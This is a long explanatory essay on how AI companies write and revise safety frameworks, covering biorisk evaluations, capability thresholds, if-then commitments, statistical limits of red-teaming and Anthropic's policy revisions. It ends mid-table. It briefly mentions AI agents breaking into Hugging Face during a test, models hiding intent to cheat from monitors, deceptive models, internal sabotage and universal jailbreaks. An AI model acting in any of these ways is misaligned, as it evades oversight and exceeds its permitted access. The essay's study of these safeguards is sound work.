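# How AI Developers Set and Revise Responsible-Development Practices Without Established Standards

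## What developers have to decide, and which standards they lack

AI developers are companies that train AI models and offer them to the public or to other firms. Before releasing a model, a developer must decide how to test it, which safeguards it needs and whether to release it at all. A safeguard is any measure that reduces risk, such as filtering the model's answers, monitoring, limiting who gets access or protecting the files that hold the model. In older industries, outside standards settle much of this. AI developers mostly write their own rules, then revise them after use, after incidents or under outside pressure. A *responsible-development practice* is any routine a developer uses to look for, judge and reduce the harm its systems may do.

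Developers have to decide, for example, whether a new model could help an amateur make a biological weapon. The easiest way to find out is to ask the model questions. This is an evaluation, a test of what a model can do or tends to do, used to inform a decision about training or release. The research institute Epoch AI examines several of the usual question sets in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*. LAB-Bench has multiple-choice questions about general laboratory biology, and WMDP covers hazardous knowledge in the style of a textbook. Epoch AI thinks another set, VCT, is much more informative because it tests the practical know-how that people pick up by working with viruses.

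Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, reports in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) that its models pass most of the tests it can run quickly. It can therefore no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but the test results do not make a strong case that the risk is high either. Anthropic also supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, partly because stronger models were available by the time the trial ended.

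Perrigo's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* reports that, when Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, its chief scientist said the model had been more effective than earlier models at advising novices on how to make biological weapons. Anthropic released it with stricter safeguards. The company describes its approach as precautionary, meaning that when it can't tell whether a model has crossed the threshold for stricter safeguards, it acts as if the model has. That seems sensible, but Anthropic had to decide without an agreed standard for judging whether this was too cautious or not cautious enough.

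### What a standard supplies

Aircraft evacuation, by comparison, has established standards. The United States Federal Aviation Administration requires the maker of an aircraft with more than 44 passenger seats to show that a full cabin can empty within 90 seconds, in darkness, with half the exits out of use. Engineers still argue about how closely the demonstration resembles a real crash, but every manufacturer uses the same measure, evacuation time, and the same limit, 90 seconds. Inflatable slides and emergency lighting are safeguards with a long record of working. The regulator, which sells no aircraft, provides an independent check.

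AI developers have parts of a shared standard, of which the measure is probably the weakest. As late as 30 November 2026, in *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI was still proposing a starting point for shared safety standards. Its proposed measure combines perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts the continuation of a text, with other evaluations. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report that draws on TechCrunch, OpenAI's chief scientist concedes that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and that the score misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. The values OpenAI has published come from its internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them.

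Each company sets its own limits, usually as capability thresholds, which are stated levels of ability at which a model requires stricter safeguards. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the research organisation METR, compares twelve companies' policies and finds capability thresholds in nine, but their wording differs. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology if it gives novices meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's threshold is the ability to "significantly help" people with a basic technical background, with no baseline year. A model could be above one company's threshold and below another's, and the wording alone isn't enough to determine which.

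Safeguards are better developed. Anthropic built classifiers, smaller models that screen questions and answers for dangerous content, and found that it could run its stricter set of protections at reasonable cost. Some other companies have added similar filters for biology. But there is no agreed limit on how often such a filter may fail, and safeguards against the most capable attackers may not exist yet. Anthropic cites researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, who judged that protecting a model's files against the best-equipped state hackers is "currently not possible".

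That leaves the independent check, or audit, which compares a system or an organisation with stated criteria. An audit is internal if the developer does it and third-party if an independent body does. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (November 2026), calls for legislation on risk assessment, on testing and auditing, and on "embedded evaluators", outsiders with access like an employee's. Anthropic has voluntarily begun working with such evaluators, but an evaluator whom a company invites in is a weaker check than a regulator who can refuse a certificate. A more basic problem is that an auditor needs criteria, and without a shared measure and limit the auditor can do little more than check whether a company followed its own policy.

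The 90-second rule is a performance standard, an agreed rule that sets a measurable result a product must reach. A process standard is an agreed rule about how an organisation manages risk. A company can satisfy one by naming a responsible manager, keeping a register of risks and reviewing it on schedule, whatever its product scores. Most AI standards so far are process standards. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for instance, names ISO 42001 and the NIST AI Risk Management Framework among its influences, and both concern how an organisation manages risk. Process standards are useful, but Anthropic could not have used them to decide whether to release Claude Opus 4.

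### The working cycle

Without a performance standard, developers repeat a cycle of describing a threat, setting a threshold, evaluating a model, choosing safeguards, deciding whether to release the model, monitoring the results and revising the rules. For the gravest risks, they set out this process in a safety framework, a published policy on how they will judge and manage those risks from their most capable models. Many frameworks are based on if-then commitments, which are promises to apply a given safeguard, or to stop, if a model reaches a given threshold. Anthropic's *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) gives an unusually open account of which staff do what, but it describes only one company in May 2024, and the organisation chart has probably changed since.

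*Describing the threat* means setting out a plausible path from a model's abilities to a severe harm. At Anthropic, the Frontier Red Team, which probes models for dangerous abilities, and the Alignment Science team did this with help from outside experts. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group approves the threat models. Anthropic found that experts disagreed about which risks to put first, even for chemical and biological weapons, which people have thought about for a long time. New generations of models also bring abilities that nobody predicted. If developers miss a threat at this stage, they won't set a threshold or design a test for it.

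*Setting a threshold* usually falls to the same specialists, with senior approval. Someone has to choose which test score counts as "significantly help." Anthropic tried to fix such results in advance, so that pressure to ship a product wouldn't lead it to relax them later, and accepted that some would be crude or arbitrary. Even so, by 2026 it reported that models had clearly approached some of its thresholds and that it was still unsure whether they had passed them. Microsoft prefers to state thresholds in words, for flexibility.

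*Evaluating* models required four teams at Anthropic in 2024. They tested a frontier model once its training had used four times the computing power of the last model tested, and they retested the company's most capable model every three months. Question sets are quick to run, but testers learn little from them about real-world risk. A trial that compares people using the model with people using a search engine resembles the threat more closely but is slow. Automated tasks, in which the model acts on its own, need realistic virtual environments that take a lot of engineering. Because the more realistic tests take so much time and engineering, METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers still behind the leaders, starts with tests that need few resources and adds further measures at higher thresholds.

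All of these methods depend on elicitation, the effort to draw out a model's best performance in an evaluation. Testers who try too little will record an ability as absent when they only failed to bring it out. Developers have to decide how hard to try, and Anthropic could find no clear distinction between trying extremely hard to elicit a dangerous ability and training the model to have it. A negative result is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how much effort went into elicitation.

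Developers rely on security engineers and trust-and-safety staff, who deal with abuse by users, to choose safeguards. In 2024, about 8% of Anthropic's employees worked in areas close to security. Developers may design a safeguard for the wrong attacker. Anthropic designed its stricter standard against thieves and misusers without state backing, and said it would not suffice for capabilities useful to groups with substantial state backing. A safeguard also may not work, so developers test it by red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system fail or cause harm in order to find weaknesses. Anthropic admitted that it was often hard to decide in advance what the safeguards should be, or even how to assess whether they worked.

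Release decisions involve executives and sometimes the board, and a safety case should support them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) defines a safety case essentially as an organised argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the method to safety-critical industries. AI developers have only started to borrow it. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) treats such cases as an aspiration and acknowledges that it is difficult to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

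OpenAI's September guidelines concern training runs, which come well before release. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report, lists the proposed reviewers as a head or vice-president of research, a safety lead and the chief scientist, each with a veto. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes how, by November, a model also needed a safety review before it could move from research to employee use, and another before it reached customers. A board committee may oversee the decisions. The obvious weakness is that the people with vetoes work for the company that pays for a delay. Still, OpenAI did hold back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet the company's own safety standards.

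*Monitoring* continues after release, through automated classifiers, rewards for outsiders who report flaws, and staff who respond when someone finds a new way around the safeguards. It can also start before release. After its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, during a test in July 2026, OpenAI extended monitoring to all internal use of models with access to tools. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the extra computing needed for the new monitoring at about 20%. Monitors can also miss problems. A model that intends to cheat is harder to catch if it doesn't write out that intention, and OpenAI has found monitoring harder as models become more capable.

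*Revising* the policy is the last step. At Anthropic a central team coordinates the policy, and the board oversees it together with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with a role in choosing directors. Anthropic (2026) lists eight versions between September 2023 and May 2026. An edit that repairs a rule can also loosen it, which makes problems hard to spot. In 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline. It then extended the interval to six months, explaining that rushed testing gives worse results. The explanation is plausible, but a company that merely wanted a looser deadline would give the same one, and readers can't tell from the new policy's text which reason was the real one.

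### Everyday harms and catastrophic ones

Most people who work on responsible AI development are never involved in biological-weapons testing. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 empirical studies of practitioners whose concerns include fairness, privacy, accessibility and whether users can understand a system's output. These practitioners use software toolkits, guidelines and documentation, and they are often the people building the product.

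The makers of a tool that ranks job applicants still follow the same cycle. They name a harm (the tool ranks women lower), choose a tolerable gap, test the tool, change the data or add a human reviewer, launch it, watch the complaints and adjust. Sometimes they can borrow a limit from older law. Under a rule of thumb that American regulators wrote in 1978, a hiring process becomes suspect when one group's selection rate falls below four-fifths of the highest group's. Most uses of a general chatbot have no limit that definite.

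Companies also revise their everyday rules. Hindustan Times' *AI has feelings?* covers an October 2026 update to Anthropic's usage policy, which requires high-risk health, legal and financial uses to involve a human with authority to change the model's recommendations. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that in the same month OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, and conceded that its models do not yet fully follow it.

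The two kinds of work differ mainly in the evidence available to developers. Biased rankings happen often enough to count, but a catastrophe should never happen, so developers have to reason from substitutes such as the biology questions. For this reason, companies tend to cover the two in separate documents. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* covers catastrophic risks and leaves other concerns to the usage policy and to research on societal impacts. But Cohere, a developer of business AI, includes illegal discrimination in its safety framework.

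### From principles to frameworks

- 2018: Google publishes its AI principles. Deng and colleagues date most technology companies' active engagement with responsible AI to this year.
- September 2023: Anthropic adopts the first safety framework, using a concept that METR introduced.
- May 2024: Sixteen companies agree to publish frameworks at the AI Seoul Summit. OpenAI and Google DeepMind already have theirs.
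- May 2025: Anthropic activates its stricter safeguards for the first time.
- December 2025: METR counts twelve published frameworks.
- February 2026: Anthropic rewrites its policy.
- August 2026: OpenAI begins rewriting its framework after the Hugging Face breach.
- November 2026: OpenAI proposes shared thresholds, and Amodei proposes legislation.

### Two questions for the evidence

Several kinds of evidence can help show whether the cycle finds problems in time and whether the revisions improve the practice. Theories of trial and error can at least describe when a cycle like this should work. Developers' own records show what they changed and the reasons they gave, while outside measurement of the policies provides evidence that does not depend on those reasons. Interviews and surveys can show whether a written rule reaches the people who build the systems. Experiments on the evaluations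 test only whether a result means what the developer takes it to mean. Observation after release and the investigations of the 2026 incidents provide the most direct evidence on timing, because in those cases investigators can compare when a problem occurred with when someone noticed it. The record of standards and audits, in AI and in older fields, can help show whether outside rules and checks make companies catch problems sooner or change what they do.

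## Arguments for and against learning by trial and error

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a problem with making rules for a new technology. As quoted in *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018), he wrote, "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen." By the time people know what harm the technology will do, businesses and habits depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. Waiting for more research only partly solves this problem. The law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that many effects become evident only once people deploy a technology and scale it up.

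### The case for small, reversible steps

Collingridge concluded that people should prefer decisions they can easily correct. As Genus and Stirling explain in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018), he cared about how quickly people would discover a mistake and how much it would cost to fix, which he called the control cost. He distrusted projects with long lead times, large units, high capital costs and specialised infrastructure, and he found these features in nuclear power, system-built tower blocks and the American space shuttle.

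AI does well on parts of this test and badly on others. A company that runs a model on its own computers can quickly add a filter or withdraw the model, but once it publishes the model's weights, the files that hold what the model has learned, it can't get them back. The data centres behind the largest models look a lot like the projects Collingridge distrusted, so a developer would find it much harder to abandon a plan to train a bigger model than to correct a filter.

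The American political scientist Lindblom (1959), in *The Science of "Muddling" Through*, argued against planning everything in advance. He imagined an administrator responsible for inflation policy who lists every relevant value, from full employment to the protection of small savings, and rates every possible policy against the list. Lindblom thought this could work only for very simple problems. He argued that officials facing complex problems instead compare a few options that differ slightly from what they already do, choose one and return to the problem later. Bendor (2015), in *Incrementalism*, judges that this critique of comprehensive planning has held up well.

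Lindblom expected the people affected by a policy to push back at each step, and he relied on their pressure to prevent the worst mistakes. AI developers tend to leave out this part of his argument. Collingridge later wrote that learning by trial and error requires interest groups to share power, "each having a veto". At AI companies, employees hold most of the vetoes over release. Users can complain or leave, but people who never used the model have no comparable way to object.

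Wildavsky, in *Searching for Safety* (1988), defended risk-taking more directly. He contrasted anticipation (predicting and preventing dangers) with resilience (recovering from dangers once they appear and learning from them). He thought resilience was usually better, partly because adding precautions doesn't always make people safer. For example, an AI developer that spends its whole safety budget on biology tests has no money left for staff who can respond to a misuse that nobody predicted.

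In *Learning from Difference* (2008), a study of how the European Union makes rules, Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin described a more organised form of trial and error that they called experimentalist governance. Central and local bodies agree on provisional goals and ways to measure progress, and the local bodies then choose their own methods. In exchange for that freedom, they report regularly and submit to peer review, which compares their results with those of bodies that tried other methods. Everyone then revises the goals, measures of progress and procedures, and the cycle repeats. Under European water law, for example, governments share the goal of "good" water status, choose their own methods for each river basin and report on the results.

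Sabel and Zeitlin thought this approach suits problems where nobody knows the best solution and nobody has the power to impose one. They also argued that participants cooperate more readily when refusing would bring something worse, such as a rule that a regulator writes alone. AI developers partly follow this model. They have provisional goals and a lot of freedom, and they publish reports. But peer review is weak, because companies seldom have to defend their tests to outsiders who could force a revision.

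### Where trial and error fails

People can learn from an error only if they survive it. Wildavsky accepted this and wrote that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm. Ten years earlier, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) had written in *The Prophylactic Presidency* that anticipation becomes necessary when the slightest error could spread through a whole system and cause a catastrophe from which nobody could recover.

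In April 1979, days after the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island, Wildavsky wrote a letter titled *Trial Without Error*. He denied that the accident refuted his view that avoiding all risk is the highest risk of all. The accident fits his theory fairly well, since the industry lost a reactor and could study what went wrong. An engineered pandemic would not leave the same opportunity. Supporters and opponents of iteration may therefore agree about the theory but disagree about how likely it is that the first serious error will be irreversible. Developers can vary their approach depending on the decision, for example by experimenting freely with how a model words its refusals while treating the publication of weights as permanent.

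Feedback can also come too late. Collingridge's advice works when people discover mistakes quickly, but a thief who copies a model's weights has reason to hide the theft. Someone who uses a model to plan an attack may take months to carry it out, and by then the developer may have released two more models with the same weakness. Customers will have built products on those models, making them expensive to withdraw. So a developer can revise its rules several times a year and still be responding to problems in models it no longer sells.

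A measure also stops measuring well when it becomes a target, a problem often called Goodhart's law. If a company promises burdensome safeguards once a model reaches a certain score on a dangerous task, its staff have a reason to hope for a low score. They can put less effort into drawing out the model's abilities, choose a different test or interpret an ambiguous result generously. Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's policy, describes this pressure in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). Passing the next thresholds would have required Anthropic to slow down or pause, and he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that its models lacked the relevant abilities. He doesn't think the company made unreasonable judgements, though he is hardly neutral on that point.

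Iteration can make a safety test less accurate, even when developers want an accurate result. If they fix a model by training it on the questions it failed, its score on those questions will rise faster than its general safety. They need new questions for each round, which makes scores hard to compare across rounds.

### What a clean record can prove

Some errors are survivable and come to light at once, but a developer still needs a great many trials to show that a failure is rare. Suppose that a filter has an unknown chance *p* of failing each time someone tries to get past it. If the attempts are independent, the chance of *n* attempts without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5%:

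(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

A developer who runs *n* trials without a failure can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*, a result statisticians call the rule of three. If the true rate were higher, *n* trials would pass without a failure less than 5% of the time.

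| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures per million attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | about 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | about one in a million | 1 |

A team that attacks a filter 300 times and never gets through has shown only that the filter probably stops at least 99% of such attacks. That may be acceptable for rude language, but it offers little assurance if a single successful attack could help someone make a weapon. Showing with the same confidence that at most one in a million attacks succeeds would require 3 million trials without a success, which would take almost a year at one trial every ten seconds.

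A program can run 3 million prompts much faster than that, but they probably won't be independent. If it produces 300 prompts by rewording ten tricks, the developer has something closer to ten trials than 300, and ten trials without a failure only put an upper bound of about 26% on the failure rate. (The shortcut gives 30% because it is less accurate for small numbers of trials.) Attackers also don't choose their attempts at random. They search for a trick that works and then share it, so a filter that stopped nearly every attempt can fail most of the time within days.

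The rule also assumes that *p* stays the same, and developers break this assumption whenever they change the model. After an update, the old trials are evidence about the old model. The developer can start counting again or argue that the new model is similar enough for the old results to carry over, but that argument needs evidence beyond the count. Giving an unchanged model new tools or new kinds of users can also alter the failure rate. The problem is worst for slow tests. Even a clear result from Anthropic's laboratory trial would have applied to a model that stronger ones had already surpassed.

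The space shuttle shows that a short record of success is weak evidence of safety. It had flown 24 times without losing a crew before Challenger broke apart in January 1986. Even if those flights had all been made under the same conditions as Challenger's last, they would have shown only, with 95% confidence, that the chance of losing a crew was below about 12% per flight. But no earlier launch had taken place in such cold weather.

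### The case for if-then commitments

If-then commitments are meant to provide some of the benefits of both anticipation and trial and error. Karnofsky, who worked with METR on the original idea in 2023, set out the argument in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). He has a financial interest in the subject because he is married to Anthropic's president and joined the company in 2025.

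His main example concerns a person with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise. The *if* is a model that could advise this person well enough to give them a substantial chance, for instance more than 10%, of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. The *then* is that the developer may offer the model only in ways that reliably stop a determined person from getting such advice, and may store it only where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it. A developer that can't do both should not release the model or even keep it. Because tests are imprecise, the developer should act when a model comes near the threshold.

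Karnofsky expected this to help people who disagree about AI. Someone who thinks dangerous models are about to arrive gets safeguards soon, while someone who thinks they are decades away agrees to little more than some testing. Evaluators know what to test for, and a company that expects to reach the threshold in two years knows when to start hiring security engineers. If several companies try different versions, regulators can later adopt the ones that worked.

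In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, published three months later, Karnofsky argues that AI companies should not wait for the research to mature before adopting policies. He compares AI with nuclear power and medicine. American nuclear regulators quantify the risk of a limited set of accidents that could damage a reactor core, and drug regulators usually ask for studies of predefined effects on health. AI risks are broader and vaguer, and nobody can study a dangerous model before one exists. He thinks mature methods could take decades, so he recommends treating early policies like the first version of a software product, which a company releases, tries out and improves. He thinks critics should worry less about missing rigour and more about how often companies revise their policies and whether they resolve the problems they list.

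This is a good argument for starting early, but a weaker one for continuing to build more capable models while the methods mature. Karnofsky calls it unappealing and unrealistic to delay until risk management is mature, mainly because that could take decades. Someone who believes that the first serious error might be irreversible could accept his estimate and conclude that developers should wait that long.

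Karnofsky himself raises several objections. Tests will probably never rule out a dangerous ability completely. The risks that companies write rules for may not turn out to be the important ones. The method also suits sudden catastrophes better than harms that build up through many small incidents, which people may handle best by reacting as they notice them. This leaves out much of everyday responsible-AI work, where discrimination or loss of privacy can accumulate without any single event triggering a rule.

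The most serious problem is probably competition. If careful companies stop at a threshold and careless ones carry on, the careless ones may end up with the most capable models. Karnofsky suggested an escape clause that lets a company abandon its commitment when a rival that doesn't follow similar rules is close to overtaking it. But the clause is most likely to apply when the race is closest, which is also when the commitment would matter most. He did not expect that voluntary promises would keep risks low, and he hoped regulation would follow, possibly in about two years. In 2026 he reported that laws had begun to require companies to have such policies, but that regulation requiring specific, ambitious safeguards was still not close.

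*Retroactive If-Then Commitments* raises another objection by imagining the rules that someone might have written in 2020. Under those rules, developers would have stopped to work out safeguards if a model behaved deceptively or pretended to share their aims. The post argues that models have now done, or nearly done, everything on such a list, so companies should pause. A defender of trial and error could reply that these would have been bad rules, since deception in a laboratory test does not necessarily mean danger outside it. That may be true, but a company can give the same kind of reply whenever a model reaches an inconvenient threshold.

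### Commitment against flexibility

A company that can rewrite its own promise to pause has the strongest reason to do so when pausing is expensive, which is also when the promise is most useful. After Anthropic abandoned some of its if-then commitments in 2026, a commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* argued that a company has not committed to a pause "if you can simply change the commitment any time". The commenter recalled Anthropic employees describing the policy as binding. Another commenter said that people had made career decisions because of the policy.

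Karnofsky answered that he had always expected a new kind of policy to change dramatically and had seen few specifics about who promised what to whom. He also acknowledged that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that the policy was binding. Readers knew the policy could change, but they could still reasonably have expected the company to adjust its safeguards and keep the promise to stop.

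Setting a rule too early also has drawbacks. Anthropic's stricter security standard led it to concentrate on a few measures, especially limits on how fast data could leave its systems, which make it harder to steal a model's weights. Karnofsky thinks those limits were a reasonable bet but worries that they drew attention away from many small, unglamorous improvements that would have protected the company against more kinds of attack. People who have to carry out a rule they find unreasonable may also follow its wording and ignore its purpose.

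Williams and Freund argue in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026) that a pause would have been a credible signal that Anthropic considered the risks serious, because it would have cost the company so much. They doubt that a company would provoke the same reaction by reporting unacceptable risk and going ahead anyway. But they never thought a pause was likely, and they prefer an honest, weaker policy to a strong one that nobody will follow. They add that a company relying on an escape clause would have an incentive to understate how much its own model adds to the risk.

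A rule can be useful even if the company can revise it. Karnofsky believes that Anthropic's filters against dangerous biology questions would be less robust without something like its policy. Building them took help from many busy teams, some with other priorities, and a public goal backed by the company's leaders made it harder for those teams to refuse. He thinks the old policy got most of its force from everyone at the company knowing about that goal. The new policy relies on embarrassment, annoyed leaders and performance reviews, which he calls a strong incentive, though weaker than the prospect of having to stop training. He concludes that goals motivate people most when they are ambitious but achievable. But what a company can achieve may be quite different from what would make its models safe.

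Much of this conflict depends on who may change the rule. Regulators could revise the 90-second evacuation limit for aircraft, but a manufacturer can't revise it to avoid failing a test. An AI company could bind itself in a similar way by requiring an outside body's consent to changes, or by keeping the old rule in force for any model already in training. Karnofsky wants it to be hard for companies to change good policies for bad reasons, but not hard to change policies in general. That seems right, but under a voluntary policy, the company itself usually judges whether its reasons are good.

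Legislation takes the decision away from companies, but it slows corrections because every amendment can start a political fight. As a compromise, Karnofsky proposes that laws require published practices and third-party audits while companies work out the details. This keeps the rules flexible but leaves companies in charge of the parts they are most tempted to loosen.

### How revision goes wrong inside organisations

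Companies can also loosen their rules without anyone deciding to be less careful. The sociologist Diane Vaughan described how this happens in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). On earlier shuttle flights, hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the booster rockets. The design did not allow for such damage, but engineers analysed it, judged that a safety margin remained and accepted it. As more flights returned safely, they came to accept worse damage, even though most of the people involved followed their procedures. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance.

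The theory predicts that an AI company will loosen its rules in small steps. A model reaches a warning score, its release causes no disaster, and the company treats that score as normal in the next version of its policy. Staff give honest technical reasons each time, and the loosening becomes obvious only when someone compares the latest rule with the first. Staff also grow more confident with every release, although the rule of three implies that a handful of safe releases provides almost no evidence about the risk of rare disasters.

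Vaughan also wrote about structural secrecy, in which the division of work hides problems. Specialists know about the deviations in their own area, but nobody sees the total. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of changes to safety frameworks, applies the idea to the notes that companies publish with each new version. In this account, the people who write the notes record the changes they intended and miss those outside their attention. If structural secrecy fully explains the omissions, the notes should leave out stricter rules about as often as looser ones.

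John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977) that organisations adopt many formal rules because outsiders expect them to. Following those rules in daily work may be inefficient or pointless, so organisations keep their official structure separate from what their staff do, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. An AI company might publish a detailed framework to satisfy governments and customers while its managers keep making release decisions much as before.

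If decoupling is occurring, frameworks should grow when outside pressure grows, and practice should change less than the documents. Companies should also be more willing to show outsiders their paperwork than to let them watch the work. Zhu also predicts that a company will advertise the commitments it adds and be quieter about the ones it loosens. Readers can check this by comparing successive versions of a framework with the company's own account of the changes. Finding this pattern would be evidence against structural secrecy as the only cause, but it would not prove intent to hide anything, since the writers may be more enthusiastic about the new parts. Normalisation of deviance is harder to detect from outside, because investigators need internal records of what staff knew when they accepted each result.

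## What developers' own policies record about how they changed

Anthropic has published the fullest public record of how a safety framework changes in use. It released nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy between September 2023 and July 2026, and the changelog in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives reasons for most of the edits. Anyone can compare the versions, so the record is good evidence of what the company changed and when, but it is weaker evidence of why, because the company wrote the reasons itself.

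### The first version

Version 1.0 sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Each level had its own safeguards. A chess program belonged at ASL-1 because it posed no meaningful risk of catastrophe. Anthropic put its 2023 chatbots at ASL-2. They showed early signs of dangerous abilities, but their advice about weapons was unreliable or no better than what a search engine could find. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or could act on its own to a limited degree. Anthropic later explained that it had deliberately left ASL-4 and above largely undefined because it could not yet tell what safeguards models several generations away would need.

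Anthropic also made two promises that became important later: to pause training if its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle, and to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. The second promise would make the company decide how to handle the next level of danger before its models reached it.

Anthropic's policy called for new tests when a model's effective compute grew fourfold. Effective compute combines the computing power used in training with improvements in algorithmic efficiency. Anthropic also aimed to design tests that would give a warning while a model's effective compute was still a factor of six below the dangerous level. A model that narrowly avoided the warning could then grow fourfold before the next test and still be below the dangerous level by a factor of 6/4, or 1.5. But this buffer only works if testers can predict what a model with six times the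 effective compute could do.

### The shortfalls of October 2024

After a year, Anthropic reviewed its own compliance and reported four shortfalls. One was the round of evaluations that finished three days late. Staff had replaced some tasks in a test of autonomy without updating the policy, though the policy arguably required an update. Some evaluations lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or having it try a task many times and keeping the best attempt. In one area, Anthropic had not designed its tests to establish the sixfold buffer. It acknowledged that it could not confidently predict the buffer with its methods, so it had relied on observation and rough predictions.

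The missing elicitation techniques seem more serious than the missed deadline, because a test that underestimates the model's capabilities may never reveal a danger that a late test could still catch. Anthropic thought the risk of a substantial underestimate was low and that all four shortfalls posed minimal risk.

Version 2.0, published at the same time, mostly changed the rules to fit what the company had been able to do. The three-month interval became six months' worth of accumulated improvements to a trained model. Anthropic dropped the fixed sixfold buffer and a rule about spending 1% of computing power on elicitation. It now had to match the effort it expected from attackers and informally estimate how much further a model's abilities might grow. Only the missing elicitation techniques led it to add a check, a system for tracking the gaps.

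Some of this is reasonable, because if a rule demands a number that nobody can calculate, staff will either break the rule or make up a number. However, Anthropic also gave up its prespecified tests, which it had used to stop itself from relaxing a threshold under commercial pressure. Staff instead had to make the case that a model was far enough from the threshold. This rightly put the burden of proof on staff, and it was practical because the company's best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one in advance. But it also gave staff more freedom to choose their evidence after seeing the results.

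Other edits made some requirements stricter and others looser. Anthropic added a threshold for models that could significantly advance AI development and began to require written reports on capabilities and safeguards. It also decided that a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own, at the level the company had first considered, did not call for ASL-3 safeguards. Reaching that level would now prompt more testing and faster preparation instead.

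### Two edits before the stricter safeguards

In March 2025, Anthropic released version 2.1 of its policy, which no longer promised to define each AI Safety Level (ASL) before reaching the one below it. Anthropic explained that dangerous abilities don't come in neat groups, so it would reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. Two months later, it released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3.

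Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported on the day of the release that the main version history on Anthropic's website did not explicitly mention the dropped promise, although a marked-up copy of the policy linked from that page did. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy outdated. Anthropic later added that its current policy contained capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete replied that the promise had also covered detailed tests for early warning signs, and that these were still missing. The changelog inside the policy now states the decision plainly, so Anthropic disclosed the change, but someone who read only the website's summary would have missed it.

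Version 2.2 took effect on 14 May 2025, eight days before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4. It narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, which concerns the theft of model weights. The standard had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state from the threats it covered. Anthropic now excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders whom a state had compromised.

Anthropic argued that a catastrophe with biological weapons would probably require many people to have access to a model without safeguards. It thought this was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a trick that gets around the safeguards for almost any question, than through theft of the model's weights. It also argued that few employees could steal the weights. For the threshold on AI research, Anthropic was mainly worried about models sabotaging the company's work from inside, which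 doesn't require theft.

The argument is plausible, though a thief who published the weights would give everyone an unguarded model at once. The timing is harder to defend, because Anthropic had reviewed the list of attackers for this standard only seven months earlier, when the reasons it gave in May would also have applied. A company that found it could not meet part of a standard in time would have made the same edit.

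### The rewrite of February 2026

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for AI research, but said that ruling out a crossing was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which was still in force, committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced this commitment with weaker ones.

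Anthropic gave three reasons. First, inconclusive results like those from its biology tests left what it called a "zone of ambiguity" around the thresholds. The company had hoped to use evidence that a threshold had been crossed to persuade governments and other developers to act, but uncertain results persuaded few people. Second, American politics had turned towards competitiveness and away from regulation. Third, Anthropic doubted that one company could meet the requirements it expected at higher levels. It considered defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 so that it could easily comply, but rejected the idea because it would defeat the purpose of the policy.

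The developer separated what it plans to do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The table shows this split for three of the four thresholds in version 3.4.

| A model can... | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
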